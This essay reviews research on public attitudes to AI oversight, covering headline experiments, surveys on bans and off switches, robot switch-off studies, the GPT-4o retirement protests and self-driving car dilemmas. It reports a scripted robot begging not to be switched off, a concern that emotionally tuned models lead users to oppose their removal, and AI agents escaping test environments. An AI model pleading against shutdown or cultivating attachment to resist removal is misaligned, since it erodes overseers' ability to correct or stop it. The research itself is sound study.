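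The heuristic also implies that people who like a measure will see few drawbacks in it. The Maryland surveys are evidence against this, since many respondents wanted compulsory testing even though they found objections to it convincing. But those respondents had read arguments on both sides. Someone who answers a one-sentence poll question in a few seconds probably relies more on feeling.

### What catastrophic headlines change

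*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on news about AI. The experiments tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from harm that AI already causes. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* complained that it does and called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts.

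The experiments took place in 2024 with 10,800 people from an online panel: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would see different content in the same style.

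Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the group that read about catastrophe differed from the group that read nothing.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31* |
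| AI can cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12* |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14* |
| Present harms are likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36* |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07* |
| Present harms would matter | May | 1–10 | −0.42* |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11* |

*Could be chance, after a correction for the number of tests.

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would appear to succeed by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

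The catastrophic headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but the effect was modest for five alarming headlines in a row. Ratings rose by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. On the ten-point scale, the increase covered only about half as much of the range.

Concern about present harms mostly held steady. The only real hint of distraction came in May, when people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less. That result narrowly missed the corrected threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. Given the June results, a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely on any of the three ten-point ratings. But the June participants were all American, so British readers may have reacted differently.

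Participants in June also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because a catastrophe could include human extinction. Perhaps many people rated both highly, or found extinction too remote to picture.

Readers seem to have changed their minds mostly about the danger described in the headlines. If the headlines had worked mainly by making readers feel bad about AI, concern about every kind of harm should have risen. Concern about present harms did rise in February, which fits that explanation, but the later increases were too small to distinguish from chance. Such a specific effect may also help explain why general concern stayed level after the Hugging Face break-in.

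The experiments can't rule out distraction in parliaments and government agencies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about funding, expertise and regulatory attention. A legislator can worry equally about biased hiring software and runaway AI, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them.

People can also be concerned about catastrophe without supporting an audit or a shutdown procedure. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants about signing a petition for responsible AI development, and in May they added questions about AI policies and feelings towards AI. Their article doesn't report the results, but the data are public, so another researcher could check whether the headlines changed people's feelings and whether support for policies changed too.

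### Worry, trust and support for a ban

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, did report support for policies, but they measured people's beliefs without trying to change them. They used a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements about two kinds of restraint:

- **Slowing AI down**, through public campaigns or government regulation.
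- **Banning advanced AI**, including AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI.

Average support was 4.8 for slowing AI down and 4.7 for a ban, both above the scale's midpoint of 4. The table shows how strongly perceived risk and trust were linked to support for each measure, in the same standardised units as the German survey on police biometric identification.

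| | Slowing AI down | Banning advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05* |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |

*Too close to zero to rule out chance.

Perceived risk had by far the strongest link to support for a ban. Among people with similar levels of trust and similar backgrounds, each extra point on the seven-point risk scale went with about 0.6 points more support. This correlation is consistent with fear raising support for restraint, but people may have wanted a ban before they came to see AI as risky.

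Agreement bias seems to have inflated average support only slightly. The survey included both the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and a statement opposing such regulation. If people had answered consistently, the two averages would have added up to 8. The averages were 4.9 for support and 3.4 for opposition, which add up to 8.3.

The risk scale combined four beliefs about the dangers of AI. Agreement averaged 3.9 that AI was likely to cause human extinction, 4.4 that it might harm the respondent, 4.9 that it might harm people in the United States, and 5.1 that it might harm future generations. Respondents therefore saw more danger for others than for themselves. Bullock and colleagues don't report which belief was most closely linked to support for a ban. If worry about future generations mattered as much as worry about oneself, that would suggest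 people can support restrictions on AI without expecting to benefit from them.

Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust the government more are more supportive of restrictions, but this holds only when comparing people with equal trust in companies and AI. Before that adjustment, the study's government trust score had almost no link with support for either policy. On the one question directly about trust, people who trusted governments more were less supportive of both policies. People who trust the government also tend to trust companies and AI, and this seems to lower their support for restrictions.

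Distrust of government can also raise or lower support for regulation, depending on what people suspect the government of. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* describes a British survey in which 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector ahead of the public when regulating AI. 89% said independent regulation was important, so at least 73% held both views. For them, distrust may be a reason to want a regulator that ministers don't control, whereas an American who expects federal officials to abuse their power has a reason to want less regulation.

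### Does the remedy seem to work?

The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model, a theory of when fear leads to action. In this model, people first judge whether a threat is serious and likely to affect them. If they decide it isn't, they ignore the warning. If they decide it is, they judge whether the proposed remedy works and whether they can carry it out. When they believe both, they act to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, for example by denying the danger or avoiding the subject.

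Suppose two smokers see the same picture of a diseased lung. One knows of a clinic that helped her brother quit, and she books an appointment. The other has failed to quit five times, and he turns the page. He may be just as frightened as she is, and a worse picture might only make him look away sooner.

The AI Policy Institute called the off switch "guaranteed" in its question, so respondents could assume it would work. A real shutdown procedure can't be guaranteed once copies of the AI exist outside the data centre. A story about agents escaping a testing environment may therefore make AI seem more dangerous and a shutdown seem less likely to work. Under Witte's model, some readers of such a story would lose interest rather than demand an off switch.

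The model is mainly about what people do themselves, but citizens don't operate the off switch. For them, the equivalent is believing that a shutdown law would work and that a vote or a letter could help bring it about. People can support the law in a poll without holding either belief, so doubts about whether it would work should reduce petition signatures more than poll support.

Bullock and colleagues' survey offers some indirect evidence that people who think governments can regulate AI are more likely to support slowing it down. Two of the three questions in its measure of trust in government asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI development, which is closer to belief in the remedy than to trust. When the researchers used only the question about trust, the link with support for slowing AI down fell from 0.16 to 0.08. People can also apparently distrust governments and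 still think regulation would work. Agreement that governments could enforce such rules effectively averaged 4.8 out of 7, while trust in governments averaged 3.1.

A German study based on a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people also found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people considered the EU's planned rules appropriate, and on their political orientation (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025, *Understanding support for AI regulation*). But people who called the rules "too strict" were probably objecting to the burden rather than doubting that the rules would work.

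Neither survey tests the central claim of Witte's model, that fear matters more when people believe the remedy works. Researchers could test this by giving participants either frightening or neutral news, then describing the same off switch as either reliable or easy for a system to evade. If the model is right, the frightening news should raise support mainly among participants told the switch is reliable.

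### Extinction, jobs and children

Gilardi says in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". But a campaign leaflet may have room for only one message, and campaigners disagree about whether that message should be about extinction.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue against focusing public messages on catastrophic AI risks, for three psychological reasons. People defend themselves against reminders of death. They underestimate exponential growth, so they find rapid AI progress implausible. They also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives, whereas a parent can easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot.

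In October 2025, a survey showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI on six themes, including jobs, children and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs scored highest and children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest overall, but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method ranks messages against each other, so one would have come last even if all 18 had moved people to act. Respondents also had to predict what would persuade them, which people are often bad at. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The most compelling message may therefore not create the most demand for a law, and the researchers didn't measure support for any policy. They work for campaign and policy organisations.

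Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, sought funding to test which AI harms would lead people to sign a petition or join a campaign group (*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Manifund). In its randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026, environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

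The trial is better evidence than the ranking because it measured a real action as well as intentions. But the index doesn't show how many people each topic moved, and the petition figure covers the whole sample. A petition for AI regulation is also very different from a demand for audits or an off switch.

Extinction messages may be weakened more by how remote the disaster seems than by its scale. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a study in which the most compelling story was about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports. A message about catastrophe might therefore do better if it described what happened to one person. The American ranking also came before the Hugging Face break-in, which may have made loss of control easier to imagine.

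ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures in public. Its warnings of catastrophe may not have been what persuaded them, because nobody tried a message about jobs on a comparable group. Backing measures in public is also easier than voting for a particular law.

Both sides could be right about their own audience. A member of parliament who is frightened by a warning can act on it by proposing a bill or questioning a minister. Most voters have no such power and may put the same warning out of their minds. Witte's model predicts this difference, but nobody has tested whether it explains ControlAI's success.

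The message may also affect which measures people want. Someone worried about biased hiring software has reason to support an audit, which could find the bias, but little reason to want a worldwide off switch, while someone worried about losing control of AI has reason to want both. People worried about jobs could demand retraining or unemployment benefits rather than oversight of AI systems. A campaign that attracts more people by talking about jobs may therefore win less support for a shutdown procedure.

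Experiments can test the effect of frightening news on policy support more directly by measuring that support than by measuring concern. In an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024), cited by Bullock and colleagues, a message about AI replacing workers raised support for AI regulation among people who knew more about technology. The result doesn't show whether those people wanted audits, shutdown powers or protection for their jobs, because "regulation" could mean any of these.

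### A race with China

Fear of a rival country can also be an argument against oversight. Opponents of AI rules often warn that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Similarly, in the German survey, worry about security went with slightly less support for a ban.

In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, most Americans chose safe AI development over keeping the United States in the lead. Everyone answered the same question, so the poll can't show whether mentioning the AI race lowers support for safety measures. The question also didn't name a specific safety measure or a rival country, and its phrase "safely and responsibly" is hard to reject.

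A randomised test could describe the same mandatory audit to three groups. The first would read only the description, the second would also read that Chinese developers face no such audit, and the third would also read that Chinese developers face an identical one. Lower support in the second group than in the first would show that the race argument reduces support. If support recovered in the third group, people would mainly be objecting to a rule that binds only their own country, and they might support an audit required by international agreement.

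The experimenters would also have to tell respondents whether the audit delays a release. If the question mentions China but not the delay, respondents have to guess how much of a lead would be lost because of the audit.

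## Reluctance to switch off a robot or lose a chatbot

Fear can raise support for control over AI, but people who pity a machine or depend on it may resist shutting it down. Each reason for resisting calls for a different remedy. When a council fells an old tree, one neighbour may feel sorry for the tree, another may miss its shade, and another may be angry that nobody asked him. An awning would replace the shade, and a public meeting might have satisfied the neighbour who wasn't asked, but neither would console the one who pities the tree.

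With AI, the equivalent reasons are pity for the system, the loss of something useful, and resentment at not being consulted. The best evidence for pity comes from laboratory studies of robots. The other two appear mainly in complaints from ChatGPT users after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model some of them had grown fond of.

### A robot that begged to stay on

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Participants planned a week's activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. They thought they were helping to test an algorithm, but an experimenter in another room chose the robot's replies.

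The robot joked and talked about itself with a randomly chosen half of the participants and kept to the task with the rest. At the end, the experimenter told each participant over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half of the sessions, again chosen at random, the robot then said, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared it would never get light again.

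Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Because people were assigned at random to hear the plea or not, it almost certainly caused most of the 28-percentage-point difference, although with groups this small the true effect could plausibly be from about 13 to 42 points.

The 14 people who left the robot on explained why in their own words, and some gave several reasons. Eight felt sorry for it, and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they left it on because they were free to choose, two were curious whether it would keep interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. Hardly anyone mentioned losing something useful, as expected, since nobody needed the robot for anything.

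The people who did switch the robot off waited 10.0 seconds on average if they had heard the plea and 4.7 seconds if they hadn't. But this delay is weaker evidence of pity than the refusals are. It came mostly from participants whose robot had kept to the task. They waited 14.4 seconds after the plea, compared with 6.2 seconds for those whose robot had chatted. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they suggest that a sudden display of fear clashed with the impression of a mere machine. If so, many participants may have been more puzzled than sorry. A few very long waits also seem to have raised the average.

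The robot's chattiness made no clear difference to how many people left it on. People liked the chattier robot more, and those who liked it more felt more stressed afterwards. So people can be fond of a robot and feel bad about switching it off, but still do it. Participants with strongly negative attitudes to robots took about as long to switch it off whether or not it had objected.

Almost all the participants were students, with an average age of 23, and they knew that cameras were recording them. Leaving the harmless robot on had no consequences for them or anyone outside the room, whereas leaving a dangerous AI system running could seriously harm other people. Even with little at stake, 70% of those who heard the plea switched the robot off.

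### When someone has told you to do it

In an earlier Dutch experiment, all 38 participants whose results the researchers analysed switched off a robot that begged to stay on. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, had people play Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with a robot called iCat. The researchers varied whether the robot gave clever or poor advice and whether it was polite or pushy. Participants read before the game that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards and that this would erase its memory and personality forever, though they were in fact free to leave it on.

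Participants took an average of 34.5 seconds to switch off the robot if it had been both clever and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. The average was 17.7 seconds if it had been only agreeable and 15.3 if it had been only clever. The group that waited longest had only eight people, and Bartneck and colleagues urge great care with the results. Timing also started while the robot was begging, so some people may just have been letting it finish. Enjoyment doesn't seem to explain the delay, because participants enjoyed the game less with the clever robot but waited longer to switch it off.

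Comparing the two experiments suggests that instructions affect whether people switch off a robot. The German participants unexpectedly got to choose, and 30% of those who heard the robot's plea left it on. The Dutch participants knew in advance that they had to switch the robot off, and none left it on. The robots and samples also differed, so this comparison is only weak evidence. But in another experiment by Bartneck, which Horstmann and colleagues describe, every participant obeyed orders to give a robot what appeared to be 450-volt shocks, even though they showed compassion for it.

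A shutdown procedure names in advance the person who must act, which puts that person in a position closer to that of the Dutch participants. A 20-second delay caused by an operator's pity would rarely matter, but a refusal could matter a great deal. These experiments give some reason to think that a clear duty makes refusal less likely.

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment exactly. The closest is a 2024 study by Őrsi and colleagues, summarised in *It was Tragic* (2025), which found that people with positive attitudes to robots were more likely than those with negative attitudes to grant a robot's request to stay on. In *It was Tragic*'s own experiments, people interpreted a robot's standard turn-off action in dramatically negative terms, so a shutdown may be upsetting even if the robot doesn't beg to stay on.

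### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. Protests spread under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative work, and because they liked its warmth. It said newer models now had these qualities and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes, so that figure probably understates how many people liked it. Business and education customers could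 keep using it in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

This time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision, although posts under the hashtag peaked around the retirement date. That peak came despite two weeks' notice, which suggests that the lack of warning wasn't the main grievance in August. But users still had no say in the decision, and by February the movement was better organised and the loss looked permanent, which may also explain the strength of the protest.

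### What users said they were losing

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another called the model a partner in a creative business and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow.

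Attachment was much more common in the 150 posts, mostly from X, collected during the first 48 hours for *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025). It appeared in 78% of Japanese posts and 38% of English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others, but with so few posts, it could also reflect which users the search found.

The largest analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers both withdrawals. It uses 61,846 posts that 6,270 accounts published on X between August 2025 and March 2026. About 22,900 of these posts gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. Each post could count towards two reasons.

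| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
| --- | --- |
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of work | 11% |

These percentages are approximate. Wu had GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, classify the posts. The only check she has published so far covers 200 posts. In it, one person's classification of the reasons agreed moderately well with that of five AI models. She hasn't yet checked the classification of users' demands this way.

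Most of these reasons concern what users would lose, such as comfort, a familiar style or a working routine. A user who grieves for a lost companion misses something that helped her, whereas a student who spares a robot because it sounds frightened gains nothing by leaving it on. Words like "kill" can express either grief or pity, so the posts are poor evidence of pity. In Wu's analysis, 12% of posts that made a demand made one in a category that includes both the ethical treatment of AI and the rights of human users.

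Resentment at not being consulted is easier to find. The most common demand was for OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users and take responsibility, which appeared in 46% of the posts that made a demand. Demands for access to GPT-4o appeared in 42%, and demands for compensation or similar redress in only 1%.

Lai also found signs that resentment is separate from grief. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than others to use rights language (28% against 15%). They also used grief and attachment language somewhat more often (19% against 13%), but that difference could be due to chance. Rights language appeared in 52% of the posts in which users wrote that OpenAI had "forced" the change on them or used similar words, though there were only 31 such posts.

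The method partly creates this link, because someone who complains about losing a choice is nearly claiming a right to choose. Wu's larger sample has a similar pattern and the same weakness. Among posts that demanded more control for users, 50% gave users' rights as a reason, while 11% mentioned trust or a relationship.

### From a lost chatbot to a legal power

Someone who posts #keep4o may still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous system, but none of these researchers asked about that. They also sampled people who cared enough to post, often repeatedly, so the samples provide little evidence of how common such feelings are among ChatGPT users, let alone voters. Heavy users of AI can also support restraint. Most daily users in Just Capital's survey wanted to pause or slow development.

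OpenAI's withdrawal was also a product decision, which its announcement attributed to low usage and better replacements. A safety shutdown, by contrast, would come with a warning of danger. That might make users more willing to accept it, but they could also be left without advance notice or a replacement.

A case closer to a safety measure arose in September 2025, when OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a model other than the one the user had chosen. Of the posts in Wu's sample that made a demand, 21% opposed this switching or other changes to how the model behaved, including its safety mechanisms. So some users objected despite the safety purpose, although some of these posts may have been about changes unrelated to safety.

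Naito argues that attachment makes later safety changes politically and commercially difficult, so companies should measure it early. The commercial part of his argument is plausible, since in August 2025 OpenAI gave in within days to what it called a subset of its subscribers. Naito didn't measure support for any regulation. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who sees the attachment itself as a safety concern, because a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal.

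A regulator could face the same pressure. A shutdown would take something away from a small group who feel strongly about it, while its benefit would be spread over a public that mostly votes on other issues. Majority support for an off switch might therefore not be much help to an official who has to use it.

Voters answering a poll also have much less reason to feel pity or loss than someone about to switch off an AI. The off-switch statement that 86% of American voters supported refers only to "the most powerful AI systems", not to a robot pleading to stay on or a chatbot they would miss. A pollster could test whether this matters by asking a random half of respondents about the AI system they use most instead. If support fell among daily users of those systems but not among occasional users, attachment or dependence would be a likely cause.

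### Does it matter whether people think AI can feel?

People who think an AI system can suffer have a reason not to switch it off. But they also have a reason to stop companies from building such systems, and they may fear a machine with feelings more than one without them.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view, for example to feel pain. The public's median estimates were a 5% chance that AI already had such experience and a 60% chance that it would by 2100. The researchers' median estimates were 1% and 70%.

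Respondents then considered how to treat and govern AI systems that have subjective experience.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public: agree | Public: disagree | AI researchers: agree | AI researchers: disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is more dangerous to humanity than AI without it | 59% | 14% | 46% | 25% |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% | 31% | 17% | 59% |
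| Governments should regulate it now | 66% | – | 41% | 40% |

A dash marks a figure that the article's main text doesn't give.

The public therefore associated AI experience more with danger and regulation than with a need to leave the systems alone. But only 31% wanted governments to ban such AI, while 41% opposed a ban. Dreksler and colleagues note that an earlier study of "sentient" AI found majority support for a ban, so the wording may matter here too.

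More respondents agreed than disagreed that AI with subjective experience deserves respect and legal protection, and 49% of the public thought it should have "computing rights", such as updates and access to energy. A right to energy could conflict with authority to cut off its electricity, but the survey didn't cover that conflict. Support for protecting the welfare of such AI was much lower than support for protecting animals, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

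These answers don't show whether belief in AI experience changes anyone's view of shutdown. Everyone was asked to imagine systems that can feel, and nobody judged the same rules for otherwise identical systems that can't. People might have wanted regulation just as much for systems that can't feel. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to judge one kind of system or the other. It would help to ask separately about building, pausing and deleting a system, because someone who accepts a pause for a system that can feel may still object to deleting it permanently.

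*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) surveyed people about something close to a ban on shutdown. Participants strongly opposed giving robots and AI a right to life, and opposed it even more when it was described indirectly, as in "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots". Their opposition weakened but didn't disappear after they received further information. A person can reject such a right for all robots and still, without contradiction, leave one robot on because it sounds afraid.

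## Self-driving cars and rules that do not protect the person who accepts them

The ChatGPT users who protested over GPT-4o were defending something they already enjoyed. A safety rule can also make people worse off so that others are safer, and the best-known evidence of how people react to such rules comes from research on self-driving cars. Suppose a car can avoid hitting ten pedestrians only by swerving into a wall, which would kill its passenger, the person who bought it. A rule that always saves the larger number would sacrifice the buyer to protect the pedestrians.

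### Six surveys about sacrificing the passenger

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans about choices like this in six online surveys and published the results in *Science* in 2016 as *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them 25 cents each. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check, typically about 10% of participants.

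Most ratings ran from 0 to 100. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order.

| Survey | Participants | What they judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 182 | Whether sacrificing one passenger is more moral than killing ten pedestrians | 76% said it was |
| 2 | 451 | The same choice with between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when it saved one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
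| 3 | 259 | How likely they were to buy each kind of car, with a family member on board | Median of 50 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
| 4 | 267 | A car that kills its passenger to save ten people | Median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for their own |
| 5 | 376 | Whether the law should enforce the sacrifice | Average below 50 in every scenario |
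| 6 | 393 | How likely they were to buy a self-driving car with and without such a law | Median of 59 without the law, 21 with it |

Participants mostly kept their moral view when they imagined themselves in the car. Even with a family member beside them, they rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale, but they were much less willing to buy a car that would make that sacrifice.

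The fourth survey most directly compares what people want for themselves with what they want for others. Participants divided 100 points among several kinds of car, first by how moral each was, then by how comfortable they were with other people having it, and finally by how likely they were to buy it. The self-sacrificing car received as many points on the question about other people as on the question about morality, but about a third fewer on the question about buying.

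A law would remove the temptation to leave the sacrifice to others, but participants tended to oppose one. In the scenario with the most support, where a self-driving car could save ten people, average agreement with a law was only about 40, although the median rating for the morality of such sacrifices was 70. Selfishness is one possible explanation, but some participants may have thought that dying for strangers is admirable and that no government should order it. Bonnefon and colleagues didn't ask participants for their reasons.

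The fall from 59 to 21 in the last survey may be mostly a reaction to what the law would make the car do, rather than to the law itself. In the third survey, which mentioned no law, willingness to buy fell from 50 to 19 when the car would sacrifice its passengers. That is a fall of 31 points, compared with 38 in the last survey, so compulsion may have added little. The comparison is rough because the samples and scenarios differed. If it holds, it is mildly encouraging for compulsory audits, because what they require is much less frightening than a car that would sacrifice its passengers.

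Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that the law could lead to more deaths by putting people off a safer technology. They cite an estimate that self-driving cars could prevent up to 90% of accidents. In a town with 100 road deaths a year, deaths would fall to 10 if every driver switched, and a law on sacrificing passengers might bring them down to 9. But if the law led a fifth of drivers to keep their old cars, those cars would cause 20 deaths and the new ones about 7, so 27 people would die instead of 10. An AI audit could similarly backfire if it delayed a model safer than the one people were using in the meantime.

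### Rare crashes and imagined purchases

Bonnefon and colleagues accept that such crashes may be exceedingly rare, but argue that they still matter because they are so emotive that they could influence buyers far more than their likelihood warrants. The surveys may also have given the crashes too much weight, because participants had just pictured one when they said whether they would buy the car. A real buyer would also consider the price and the daily commute.

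The scenarios also assumed, unrealistically, that the passenger was sure to die and the pedestrians were sure to live. A real car would have to compare probabilities, and a buyer might more readily accept a car that slightly raised her own risk than one that was certain to kill her in such a situation.

*What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions against drawing early conclusions from surveys like these, because the answers might not reflect the real situation. Nobody in the surveys had to spend money on a car. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves describe the gap in purchase ratings as public sentiment that may not last, since it was measured at the very start of a new issue.

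The gap also depends on who is in the car. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) notes that in the third survey, participants who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimises deaths. It adds that cars carry fewer than 1.5 people on average, so more than half carry only the driver. On this reading, people were protecting their families more than themselves. A test of "direct individual benefit" that compares the respondent only with strangers would miss this, because a parent may care more about how a rule affects her child than how it affects her.

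The rule can also protect the people who accept it, because car passengers are pedestrians at other times. Of the eleven people in the example with the wall, ten are on foot and one is in the car. Someone who didn't know which of the eleven she would be would have a 10 in 11 chance of dying if the car protected its passenger, and a 1 in 11 chance if it saved the larger number. Survey participants were asked to imagine themselves as passengers, whom the rule could only hurt. They might have welcomed the law if they had been asked to imagine themselves as pedestrians.

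In the later commentary *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan treat ethical dilemmas as only one of three obstacles to adoption. The others are overreaction to accidents and the difficulty of seeing how the cars make decisions. An outside audit might reduce that difficulty.

### Giving up control in return for a gain

A driver who buys a self-driving car gives up control and expects a benefit in return. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, measured how people weigh control against benefit when someone or something else decides for them.

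In their first experiment, 211 British adults imagined investing 10% of their monthly income. They could leave the decision to a human expert or to an algorithm. The researchers varied two features of each at random:

- **Benefit:** The expected return was either 21% or 3%.
- **Control:** Participants either had the final say over the investment or had no influence on it at all.

Participants then marked their preference on a seven-point scale from "definitely the expert" to "definitely the algorithm". A second experiment repeated the test with 210 people and a real £1 to invest. In the third, another 210 people imagined a dating service in which an expert or an algorithm would choose their date. The benefit was the accuracy of the match, either 95% or 75%.

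| | Investing, imagined | Investing, real £1 | Dating, imagined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift towards the option with the higher benefit | 2.1–2.4 points | 1.9–2.0 points | 1.2–1.3 points |
| Shift towards the option that left the participant in control | 0.5–0.7 points | No clear shift | 1.7 points |
| Variation in preferences explained by benefit | 46% | 46% | 18% |
| Variation explained by control | 3% | Under 1% | 28% |

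In investing, benefit mattered far more than control, though control mattered more in dating. By these estimates, most people would choose an investment algorithm that offered 21% and ignored their wishes over an expert who offered 3% and asked for approval.

Schaap and colleagues attribute the difference to the setting, since a good investment is easier to define than a good date. Their choice of numbers may also have contributed, because a 21% return is seven times a 3% return, while 95% accuracy is only about a quarter higher than 75%. The dating services might have produced the same pattern as the investments if one had matched people correctly 95% of the time and the other 14%.

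An earlier study by the same team, with more than 1,000 participants, also found that people cared about both features. According to AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision-making* (2023), people were more willing to let an algorithm invest for them if they could see its choices before any money moved. Schaap says in the article that people often call algorithms frightening in general, but in concrete situations "the objections suddenly fall away".

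In these experiments, control means a personal veto over a decision about one's own money or love life. A shutdown procedure gives the veto to a regulator or a company, and users have no say in audits either. So the results don't show how much people value public control over AI, but they do suggest that a clear personal gain can outweigh general unease about machines. Someone who tells a pollster that AI needs strict oversight may still choose an unaudited assistant if it does her tax return better.

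### An audit as a public good

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A flood barrier, for example, protects every house behind it, including those whose owners refused to pay for it. Audits of the most powerful AI models are similar. If an audit stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, it protects people who have never used the model, as well as those who campaigned against the audit.

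Some audits do protect the people who accept them. An audit that checks whether an assistant leaks its customers' data mainly protects those customers, who may be willing to pay for it.

This example uses invented figures to show how a person can want a rule but choose not to pay for it voluntarily. Ten million people use AI assistants. If every assistant had to pass an audit, each person's chance of dying in an AI disaster would fall by two in a million per year. The audits would add $12 a year to each subscription.

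To compare these, we need to put a price on the lower risk. The US government generally values a statistical life at $10 million when it sets safety rules, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Two millionths of that is $20, so the audits are worth about $20 a year to each person.

Dana, one of the ten million, can vote on a law that would make the audits mandatory. If it passes, she pays $12 and gains $20, so she votes for it.

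Now suppose there is no law, and Dana can choose between an audited assistant and an otherwise identical unaudited one that costs $12 less. The danger falls in proportion to the share of customers who choose audited assistants. Dana's own subscription therefore lowers her risk by only a ten-millionth of the full reduction, which is worth far less than a cent. The table shows how much better or worse off she is than if nobody bought an audited assistant.

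| | Dana buys the audited assistant | Dana buys the unaudited assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone else buys audited assistants | +$8 | +$20 |
| Nobody else buys an audited assistant | −$12 | $0 |

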